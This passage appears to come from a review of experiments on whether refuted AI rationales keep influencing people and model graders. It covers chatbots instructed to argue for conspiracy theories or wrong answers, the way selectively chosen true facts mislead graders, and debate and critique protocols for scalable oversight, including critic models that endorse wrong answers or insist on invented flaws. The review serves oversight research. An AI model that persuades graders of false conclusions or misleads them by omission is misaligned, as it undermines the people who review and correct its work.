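$$M_{11} - M_{00} = \text{retained share} \times (M_{10} - M_{00}) + (M_{01} - M_{00})$$

The last term is the effect of the correction by itself. Suppose people in both projects kept half of the original influence. If the 77-word debunking had no effect of its own, the economics readers would end 0.43 standard deviations above the control group, close to the 0.48 in the table. If the corrective conversation by itself lowered belief by 12.1 points, as the conversation against the theory did, participants in Study 1 would end 5.3 points below their starting level, close to the actual 5.8. So a retained share of about half fits both results, even though one group ended above its baseline and the other below.

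The calculation rests on guesses about two effects that nobody measured, so it doesn't show that the true share is half. Study 2 fits less well and would need a share of about 80%. But the calculation shows that the two projects' findings about residual influence could be consistent. Alternatively, the conversation may have removed nearly all the influence and the short debunking less than half.

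The conversation was probably the better correction, because it dealt with the specific false claims each person had heard and let people reply and ask about points that still bothered them. Spearing and colleagues think their debunking had a modest effect partly because it didn't address every misleading argument. However, neither project varied the length or specificity of the correction, so it's unclear how much either contributed to the difference. The warehouse-fire experiments also showed that more detail doesn't always help.

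The topics also differed. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, so the correcting chatbot could often show that the conclusion was wrong. The debunking could show only that the evidence for a disputed economic policy was bad, and the debriefing in the firefighter experiments had the same limitation. A critique that proves an answer wrong should affect a grader more like the conspiracy correction, and one that shows only that the argument is bad should work more like the debunking.

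The questions may also have contributed. The conspiracy studies asked people directly how confident they were that the theory was true. The economics experiments averaged agreement with seven related statements, some of which readers might have accepted as their own conclusions. The results of Madsen and colleagues suggest that questions about related statements may detect influence that a single belief rating would miss.

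### Learning of the deception

Participants in the conspiracy studies learned that the chatbot had probably misled them, and the correcting chatbot had the first chatbot's instructions. Readers who received a debunking learned that an article was inaccurate, but only those who also got the prior warning had read that people can use AI to mislead others on purpose. The readers who got both ended closest to the control group. This fits the idea that people let go of an argument more completely when they have reason to doubt both the argument and its source.

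Evidence from retracted news makes this less certain. Connor Desai and Reimers found no detectable benefit from explaining that a false claim had been a lie. However, their participants learned that a character in a story had lied, while the conspiracy participants learned that someone had misled them personally. The conspiracy participants might have lowered their ratings partly out of annoyance. That study also didn't measure belief between the written disclosure and the corrective conversation, so it's unknown which reduced belief more. An extra rating at that point would show how far belief falls when people know they were misled but haven't yet heard what was wrong with the argument.

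### Timing and the wish to please

Timing can't easily explain the different results. Participants in both projects received the correction within minutes and rated their beliefs almost immediately afterwards. If anything, anchoring should have made the AI's influence last longer in the conspiracy studies, because participants had already recorded a higher rating before the correction, while the economics readers gave their ratings only once, at the end.

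Because the delay was short, both results are limited evidence about lasting belief. Participants could later forget the correction and drift back toward believing the conspiracy theory, as people did with corrected claims in the month-long experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues.

It is harder to rule out that participants wanted to please the researchers. By the third rating in the conspiracy studies, they had confirmed that they had probably heard false claims, had read a rebuttal, and were using the same slider again, so the expected response was obvious. Some may have lowered their rating by more than their belief had fallen, which would help explain why the average ended below its starting level. The economics readers could also guess that they were expected to disagree with a debunked article, but they had no earlier rating to revise.

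Costello and colleagues argue that pressure to please the researchers is not a serious problem. They cite evidence that participants in online experiments rarely adjust their answers to suit researchers. They also point out that the case for a conspiracy theory raised belief but had little effect on what people would post on social media, although the pressure would have been the same for both. This defense is reasonable for the results from the first conversation but weaker for the final rating, which came after the researchers had openly told participants that the information was false. A later survey that didn't mention the experiment would be a better test.

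Differences in the strength of the correction seem the most likely reason for the opposite results, though how obvious the expected answer was may also have contributed. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI-written falsehoods are either easy or especially hard to undo.

### Effects beyond the corrected belief

In Study 1, when the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, people believed that theory more and also became somewhat more inclined to believe others it had not discussed. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 when the chatbot argued against the theory. People also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, more informative and less adversarial than the arguments against it. The researchers collected these ratings before the correction and afterwards asked again only about the original theory, so it is unclear whether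 the correction also reversed the other changes or left people with a slightly more conspiratorial outlook.

A correction that rebuts false claims can also miss arguments built from true ones. In Study 1, the fact-checking software rated only about a quarter of the chatbot's claims for a conspiracy theory as false. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 points. In Study 3, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. In about 15% of conversations, it didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it instead. Across all conversations, belief still rose by 4.6 points.

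The chatbot could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. An AI rationale can mislead a grader in the same way, for example by quoting three genuine lines from a story and omitting a fourth that changes their meaning. A critic that checks each quotation for accuracy would find nothing wrong. To refute the rationale, the critic would have to supply the missing line and explain why it matters.

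### When a chatbot corrects its own mistake

In the conspiracy studies, a new chatbot delivered the correction. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested whether the source of a correction matters. In the study, 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common misconception about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated their belief in the statement on a seven-point scale. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage.

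| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The falls in belief did not differ significantly between the groups. The reported statistics imply that the analysis included only about 102 people, or 34 per group, so it could have missed a difference of as much as a point between Drew and Dr. Kerry. The experiment doesn't show the advantage that Walter and Tukachinsky found for corrections from the original source, but it is too small to rule one out. It also can't show how much of the false statement's influence remained after correction, because all participants saw the statement.

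Drew's credibility did depend on who corrected it. People rated Drew as more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself than when the correction came from outside. In their comments, several took the self-correction as a sign of honesty or an ability to learn. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damaging a chatbot's credibility. However, they measured credibility only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no mistake, so Drew may still have lost some credibility when it corrected itself.

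People who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their belief more, but only when Drew delivered the correction. The correlation was moderate (0.38) and comes from a group of about 33 people, so the result needs repeating.

Sen and Lee recommend that social chatbots correct their own mistakes because this preserves users' trust. In AI review, preserving trust could be a disadvantage. After a model gives a convincing rationale for a wrong answer, a grader has good reason to check its next rationale more closely. If the model withdraws the rationale itself, the grader may revise the rating as much as if someone else had refuted it, but remain more willing to believe what the model says next.

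## What AI-assistance studies show about revising a judgment

Many experiments have measured how far people change their minds after getting advice from an AI system. Participants usually answer a question on their own, see the AI's answer, often with an explanation, and then answer again. A grader who forms an opinion of an answer before reading the model's rationale is in a similar position. Most of these experiments end with the second answer, so participants are never told that the explanation was wrong and asked the same question again. The results therefore show how strongly advice affects people, and sometimes whether its effect carries over to later tasks, but not how much of the effect would survive a refutation.

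### Switching, confidence and weight of advice

The simplest measure is whether people switch to the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) counted only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, since someone who already agrees can't switch. Within those cases, over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers people adopt, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones they reject.

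Counting how often people switch sides misses smaller changes in belief. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*) asked 304 people to rate their belief in claims from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also moved ratings toward the AI's position but made fewer people change sides. A surprising number of ratings moved away from the AI's position, often because participants had misunderstood which side it took. An experiment on refuted rationales would need to check for such misunderstandings, because a rationale that people misread can look like one that has lost its influence.

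When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, the AI predicts 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is negative if people move away from the advice and undefined if their initial estimate already matched it. It is also unstable when the initial estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 58%, sees a prediction of 60% and ends at 56% has a weight of −1 after moving only two points.

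The weight of advice can't replace a refutation-only group as a way to measure residual influence, even if $F$ is the estimate people give after the refutation. Suppose a critic tells the pathologist that the AI counted inflammatory cells as tumor cells, and the pathologist lowers the estimate from 50% to 44%. The weight appears to have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. But the critique may also have alerted the pathologist to the same mistake in the initial estimate. If a colleague who heard about the inflammatory cells but never saw the AI's prediction went from 40% to 36%, the comparison between 44% and 36% shows that the prediction still adds 8 points, down from 10.

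### How much weight experts give to an AI's estimate

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gave 28 pathology experts the task used in this example. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images and, after a two-week break, did so again with an AI's predictions in view. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

The experts' estimates were generally more accurate with the AI, but in about 7% of cases a wrong prediction led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier estimate. Time pressure increased the prediction's weight, although the expert's estimate still counted for slightly more. Experts under time pressure did not abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did abandon one, their errors were larger.

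Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight experts gave the AI's estimates as moderate anchoring, but nearly equal weighting can be reasonable, because averaging two independent and similarly good estimates is usually sensible. In the older research they cite, people tended to underweight advice. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and Pálfi and colleagues (2022) found a weight of 0.54 among general practitioners who used an AI to assess cancer risk. The 7% of cases in which experts gave up a correct estimate are better evidence of harm than the average weight.

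The two-week break also makes the weight hard to interpret. By the second round, the experts had probably forgotten most of their first estimates and were judging the images afresh. If the AI was accurate, a careful second look could have moved their estimates closer to its prediction even if they ignored it. A control group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how much of the apparent weight came from this effect.

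Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This may not hold for a refuted rationale, because the experts saw only a number, without an argument they could fault.

### What people keep when the AI is gone

*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people learn something false from a wrong explanation for a correct answer. In the main task, 160 people each sorted 12 photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. One group worked alone, and the others saw the correct style from GPT-4o. Some of them also saw a correct explanation, and others saw a wrong one that pointed to features of a different style. Everyone then classified six new images without help and described each style in writing. A language model scored the descriptions.

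| Group (40 people each) | Correct in main task | Correct afterwards, without AI | Score for written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| AI's answer with a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| AI's answer with a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task afterwards, but the evidence for this is weak. The group with wrong explanations scored 9 points below the group with correct ones, which is about half an image out of six. They treat this difference as significant with a one-sided p-value of .085, although the usual limit is .05. The difference could also arise because correct explanations helped, not because wrong ones did harm. Comparing the group with wrong explanations to people who saw only the AI's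 answers is a better test of harm, and that gap was 2 points (p = .356). People with wrong explanations still did better than those who had no AI, probably because they had seen 12 correct answers.

The written descriptions give slightly better evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations scored about 8 points lower than those who had seen only the answers (p = .046), but not significantly lower than either of the other groups. The people who read wrong explanations may have learned to recognize the styles while picking up some false ideas about what defines them. In AI review, a critic that looks only for wrong answers would not challenge these wrong explanations, because the answers they support are correct.

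Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report clearer carry-over, which they first found in 2023. Participants, acting as clinicians, decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. The answer depended only on whether a sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI labeled 60 samples and mislabeled all ten that had a particular 40/60 split of colors. The researchers then told participants that the AI had been disconnected and gave them 25 more samples, including five with that split.

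Some participants had received information about the AI's reliability beforehand. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| What participants learned beforehand | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 students): nothing about reliability | 29% | 19% |
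| Experiment 1: 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2 (198 people): nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |

In the first experiment, the groups differed significantly only in the second half of the assisted phase, when participants without information about reliability followed the AI more and more. The differences were no longer significant once the AI was gone. In the second experiment, the general warning had a significant overall effect (p = .005), and there was no sign that it weakened after the AI was gone. The information did not significantly change how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in either experiment.

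Neither of these experiments had a group that worked without the AI throughout, so some of the later errors could have been ordinary mistakes. A third experiment added such a group. The warning again gave some protection, but people who received both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who never had the AI.

Recognizing that the AI made mistakes wasn't enough to keep people from making errors. In the first experiment, participants given no information about the AI's reliability estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, when the true figure was 17%. Their estimate was the most accurate of any group, yet they made the most errors.

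The AI gave only labels, so participants had no argument to remember. Nobody told them which labels had been wrong, so disconnecting the AI didn't refute anything. The experiments show that people can keep making an AI's mistakes after it is disconnected, even when they know the correct rule.

### Reasons why the AI may be wrong

A counter-explanation gives reasons why the AI's recommendation may be wrong, which makes it the closest thing in these studies to a critique. Srinivasan and Thomason tested counter-explanations with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

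People's trust in the AI predicted whether they followed its next recommendation. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI show counter-explanations when trust was high and supporting explanations when it was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Those are the best results from several settings, and each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public. Forcing people to pause before answering also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance.

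Unlike a refutation, a counter-explanation appeared because the user's trust was high, whether or not the AI had made a mistake. Since the simulated AI was right in 64% to 71% of cases, many counter-explanations must have argued against correct advice. Participants also read the counter-explanation before giving their final answer, and the basic advice gave them only an answer and a confidence level, with no rationale to accept first. The results therefore show that opposing reasons can prevent some bad decisions, but not that they can undo the effect of an argument people have already accepted.

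### Whether bad advice protects against the next argument

A refuted rationale could affect how people respond to the same model's next one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. Over the first four conversations, it was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

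In the first experiment, the 123 participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, so those with a consistently wrong advisor saw four of its arguments proved wrong in a row. The 128 participants in the second experiment received no feedback. Both experiments ended with a question on which the participant had been unsure.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not. The final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how many people adopted the advisor's answer to the final question.

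| Final question and form of advice | Advisor's record so far | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, conversation | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Participant unsure, conversation | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Participant unsure, conversation | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct, conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Participant sure and correct, conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
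| Participant sure and correct, hint only | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Participant sure and correct, hint only | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference. With feedback, a bad record clearly made the advisor's next argument less persuasive, but 61% of unsure participants still gave in. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Among participants who were sure of a correct answer, 21% gave in to a consistently wrong advisor, compared with the 3% expected by chance. This difference was not significant (p = .067), but the group had only about 50 people, so the result is poor evidence that the advisor had no influence.

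People could distrust the advisor and still follow it. In the first experiment, participants rated the consistently wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, although most had just accepted its final answer. Similarly, Spearing and colleagues found that, for the ChatGPT article, a warning lowered trust in AI without detectably reducing the argument's influence.

Participants without feedback had also resisted some of the advisor's false claims. In the first conversations of the second experiment, a false argument persuaded 54% of those who disagreed with it, while a true one persuaded 88%. But resisting false claims didn't make participants more skeptical later. The researchers suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. A grader who rejects a rationale might likewise learn little about the model unless someone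 confirms that the rejection was right.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the first two experiments, in which about 90% of people followed the advice even without feedback, leaving little room for an increase. It fits the third less well, because people there trusted the advisor more after learning that it had always been right. Its success rate in getting them to abandon correct answers they had been sure of rose from 38% to 67%. A good record may therefore make a model's next wrong rationale more persuasive.

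A fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with human advisors and gave all participants feedback. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people on the final question if it had been right on every earlier one, and 55% if it had been right on half of them. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human advisors may have gained less from a good record because they often explained even correct answers badly.

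In Jones and colleagues' study, participants' knowledge of a subject didn't predict whether they resisted the model, although experience was associated with less reliance on AI among the pathologists. These results may not conflict, since most of Jones and colleagues' participants were students rating their own knowledge, and few considered themselves advanced. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

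Participants received no payment for accuracy, which may have made them easier to persuade. More importantly, they never judged a question again after learning its answer, so the experiments don't show whether the refuted arguments kept any influence. They do show that refuting earlier arguments can weaken a later one.

### Adding a refutation to these designs

Participants who had just seen the official answer could repeat it, so asking them the same question again would not be enough. A study could avoid this by using a critique that gives reasons without an official verdict, as in most AI review, or by asking a new question that depends on the same reasoning.

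In one question, Jones and colleagues asked about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Some advisors had to argue that it reaches half its day-10 size on day 5, when the right answer is day 9. After the argument is refuted, an experimenter could ask when the starter reaches a quarter of that size. People who understood the correction will answer day 8, but those who only memorized "day 9" might still reason as the advisor did.

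Spitzer and colleagues' experiment has two of the four groups needed to measure residual influence: people who saw only the AI's answers and people who also saw wrong explanations. Researchers could add two more groups like these, tell both which features really belong to each style, and compare their scores. But the explanations would need to mislead people more, because an initial effect of 2 points leaves almost nothing for a correction to remove.

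Vicente and Matute's task would need a similar change. Before the phase without AI, some participants would learn which samples the AI had mislabeled. People who had worked alone from the start would receive the same information, perhaps as a description of a common mistake. Any remaining difference in errors would come from having worked with the AI.

Such experiments would also need more people. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the true residual influence is 9 points, as in the invented example at the start. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, each of the two groups would need about

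$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{25}{9}\right)^2 \approx 121$$

people, three times as many as in Spitzer and colleagues' groups. The initial judgment that most AI-assistance studies already collect would help here. If it had a correlation of 0.5 with the final rating, adjusting for it would reduce the number to about 91 per group.

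## Experiments in which a critique or opposing argument reaches the judge

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways that people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones. Its experiments often give a judge a critique or an opposing argument and measure how often the judge then picks the right answer. Most AI-assistance studies, by contrast, never give participants an argument against the AI's explanation.

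### What the judge reads, and in what order

In consultancy, the judge sees an argument for only one answer, so its own questions are the only challenge to the rationale. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave a model, the consultant, an answer to defend, let a judge model question it for a few rounds, and then had the judge choose between two answers. They ran every question twice, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once.

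In debate, two models defend opposing answers, usually for three rounds, and the judge reads the transcript before choosing an answer. The judge therefore sees each side's rationale alongside the other side's objections. The debaters may write at the same time or take turns, but one argument always appears first in the transcript.

In answer-then-critique, the judge reads only two messages, an answer from one model and a critique of it from another. This setup is closest to the grader's situation in the opening example, except that the grader had already approved the answer when the critique arrived. The judges in the experiments below gave no verdict between reading the rationale and reading the critique.

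Early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. As Kenton and colleagues recount, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short, human-written debates about questions on long stories did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between models did help when only the debaters could see the story. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but when judges could see everything the debaters saw, it had little or no advantage over letting them answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in model-written code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), although critics also reported flaws that weren't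 there.

Kenton and colleagues also tested models defending the answer they would have chosen themselves, which is more like a real rationale. These choices were right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. In consultancy, where only one model argued, judges were about as likely to be convinced when the choice was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against the choice, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

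### Human judges in debate and consultancy

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that the idea was not viable.

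Participants first chose between two general claims, such as that someone had built reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one ever had. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, they either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, or questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. Finally, they chose again.

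| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 73.4 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = .028), but the small decline with consultancy was not. About the same share of people changed from wrong to right in both groups, but of those who started out right, 4 of 38 abandoned their answer after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. The opposing argument therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping people from being talked out of a correct belief.

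Final accuracy alone is weaker evidence for debate. The two groups ended 9 points apart, which could easily be chance with so few people. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

Consultancy also raised confidence by 16 points without making people more accurate. A grader who has read only the rationale may therefore feel well informed when they most need a critique.

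### Prior confidence and related questions

People who were less confident before the debate gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more accuracy than confident people, depending on the cutoff between the groups. None of these differences was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that confident judges are harder to correct.

Confidence after the debate was more informative. When participants read a debate and answered the same question again, 61.3% of their final answers were right. This rose to 74.0% among answers given with a confidence of at least 75.

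Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. After the debate on American policy, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed their general belief about supersonic aircraft, they should have done better on this question too.

They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The result was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transferred, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the group that answered the debated question. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is −15.0 to 13.3 points, so a large loss in transfer is also possible.

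Discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy. When people discussed their answers in groups, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Combining answers without discussion worked better. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

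### Whose belief the debate corrected

The beliefs that Carro and colleagues measured beforehand were the judges' own and had not come from an AI rationale. The experiment therefore shows that debate can correct mistaken beliefs people already hold, but not whether it removes a belief that an AI has just argued them into.

A wrong belief that came from a rationale could be harder to correct than these participants' errors. Many of them were probably guessing, since their average confidence was below 60, and someone who guesses has few reasons for their answer. A grader persuaded by a rationale has an argument for the wrong answer and may have added reasons of their own, as the students who explained the firefighter cases did.

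A false claim that a grader learned five minutes ago could also be easier to correct than one that fits a long-held view. People who had the general claim wrong gave the right specific answer only 20.0% of the time before the debate and 44.4% after it, still below chance. For some of them, the false statement fitted a view of technology they had held for years. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

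### Mixed results for model judges

Carro and colleagues repeated the test with model judges. Because the models could already answer many of the questions, they also ran versions in which the judge's instructions gave it a true or false general belief. The table shows the share of specific questions the judges answered correctly before and after a debate.

| Model judge | No belief supplied | False general belief supplied |
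|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

With no belief supplied, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though not quite significantly (p = .068). With a false belief supplied, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved further from the truth after reading both sides, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved toward it.

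The second column may not show that models cling to a refuted belief, because the false belief was part of the judge's instructions. The judge was told to answer from an assigned perspective, but also to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. These instructions still applied while the model read the debate, so a judge that kept its wrong answer may have been following them. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If the belief had come from a rationale instead, the judge would have had no instruction to keep holding it.

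Claude Sonnet 4 behaved differently in consultancy. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it was given a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it was given a false one. The researchers think it tended to defer to its only adviser, regardless of its prior belief.

### The order of the arguments

Carro and colleagues presented each debate to the model judges twice, once with the argument for the true statement first and once with it second. The order made a large difference for three small open-source models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy after the debate.

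| Model judge | True belief supplied, right argument first | True belief supplied, right argument second | False belief supplied, right argument first | False belief supplied, right argument second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2% | 58.3% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 53.4% | 39.8% | 22.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 71.6% | 19.8% | 27.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison | 90.9% | 96.0% | 7.1% | 9.1% |

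The order effect did not depend on the supplied beliefs. Without them, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models therefore sided with the first argument in about 70% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

In answer-then-critique, the rationale normally comes before the critique, so a judge with this bias would favor the rationale regardless of its quality. But in the version for human judges, Debater 1 always defended Statement 1. If the models saw the same layout, they may have preferred the first option listed rather than the first argument they read, and the bias may have little to do with a first impression that resists correction.

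Order effects also vary between experiments. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which judges favored the second speaker when debaters took turns. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often preferred one position, more so in debate than in other set-ups, but average accuracy didn't differ significantly when the researchers used both orders. Whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or in turn made no significant difference either.

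### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic could agree with the answer, and it decided whether to do so based on the answer, before either side had made any speeches.

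The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of answers deserving that verdict that the judge gave it to. A judge that approves every answer therefore scores poorly even if most answers are correct.

Compared with consultancy, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of the five pairs of models and had no detectable effect in the other two. The critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones in the three pairs that improved, and about equally good in the other two. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that improved were also the most capable.

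Some of the apparent benefit of a critic can come from a judge that does badly without one. In one comparison, Elasky and colleagues gave the same programming transcripts to a larger judge. The advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge found more of the errors without help. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also reduced the advantage, to 7.3 points.

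### Why one critique was enough

The judge did about as well with only the answer and the critic's first message as with a full debate. In the three pairs where debate helped, the two formats produced the same verdict on 94% to 99% of answers. Kenton and colleagues similarly found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

The first critique probably contained most of what the judge could use. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree with a given total of subtree sizes. A judge that saw only the answer reran the sample inputs and approved it. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree. The judge confirmed the error by building a three-node example, where the total must be at least 5, and after that more speeches could add little.

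Additional text did not make up for the lack of an independent check. Adding a second consultant that defended its own answer made no significant difference in one programming pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points in another.

A judge that relies on a critic also inherits the critic's mistakes. Critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented flaws. With Claude Opus 4.6 as critic and Opus 4.5 as judge, the critic approved about half of the wrong answers. Critics invented flaws in 1% to 2% of all answers on the puzzles and 3% to 11% on the programming problems.

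Some critics also kept claiming a nonexistent flaw after the proposer corrected them. In one programming task, the critic skipped a step when tracing correct code, then repeated the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the missing step. In a puzzle, another critic misread a 6 as a 7 and insisted on the 7 after the proposer quoted the row again. Each example is a single transcript that the researchers chose to illustrate a type of failure, so the examples show that models can do this but not how often.

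### When judges stopped checking

A sound critique helps only if the judge tests it. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning and record whether each judge had done its own checking, for example by tracing the code or testing a counterexample. The table shows how often judges did so when they reached the right verdict.

| Pair (stronger model / judge) | Answer only | Answer and defense | Answer and critique | Full debate |
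|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, programming | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, programming | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the last two pairs, where debate didn't help, judges checked much less once a critic was involved and tended to summarize the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The percentages come from samples of about 50 to 90 verdicts, and no person checked the reviewing model's labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling error.

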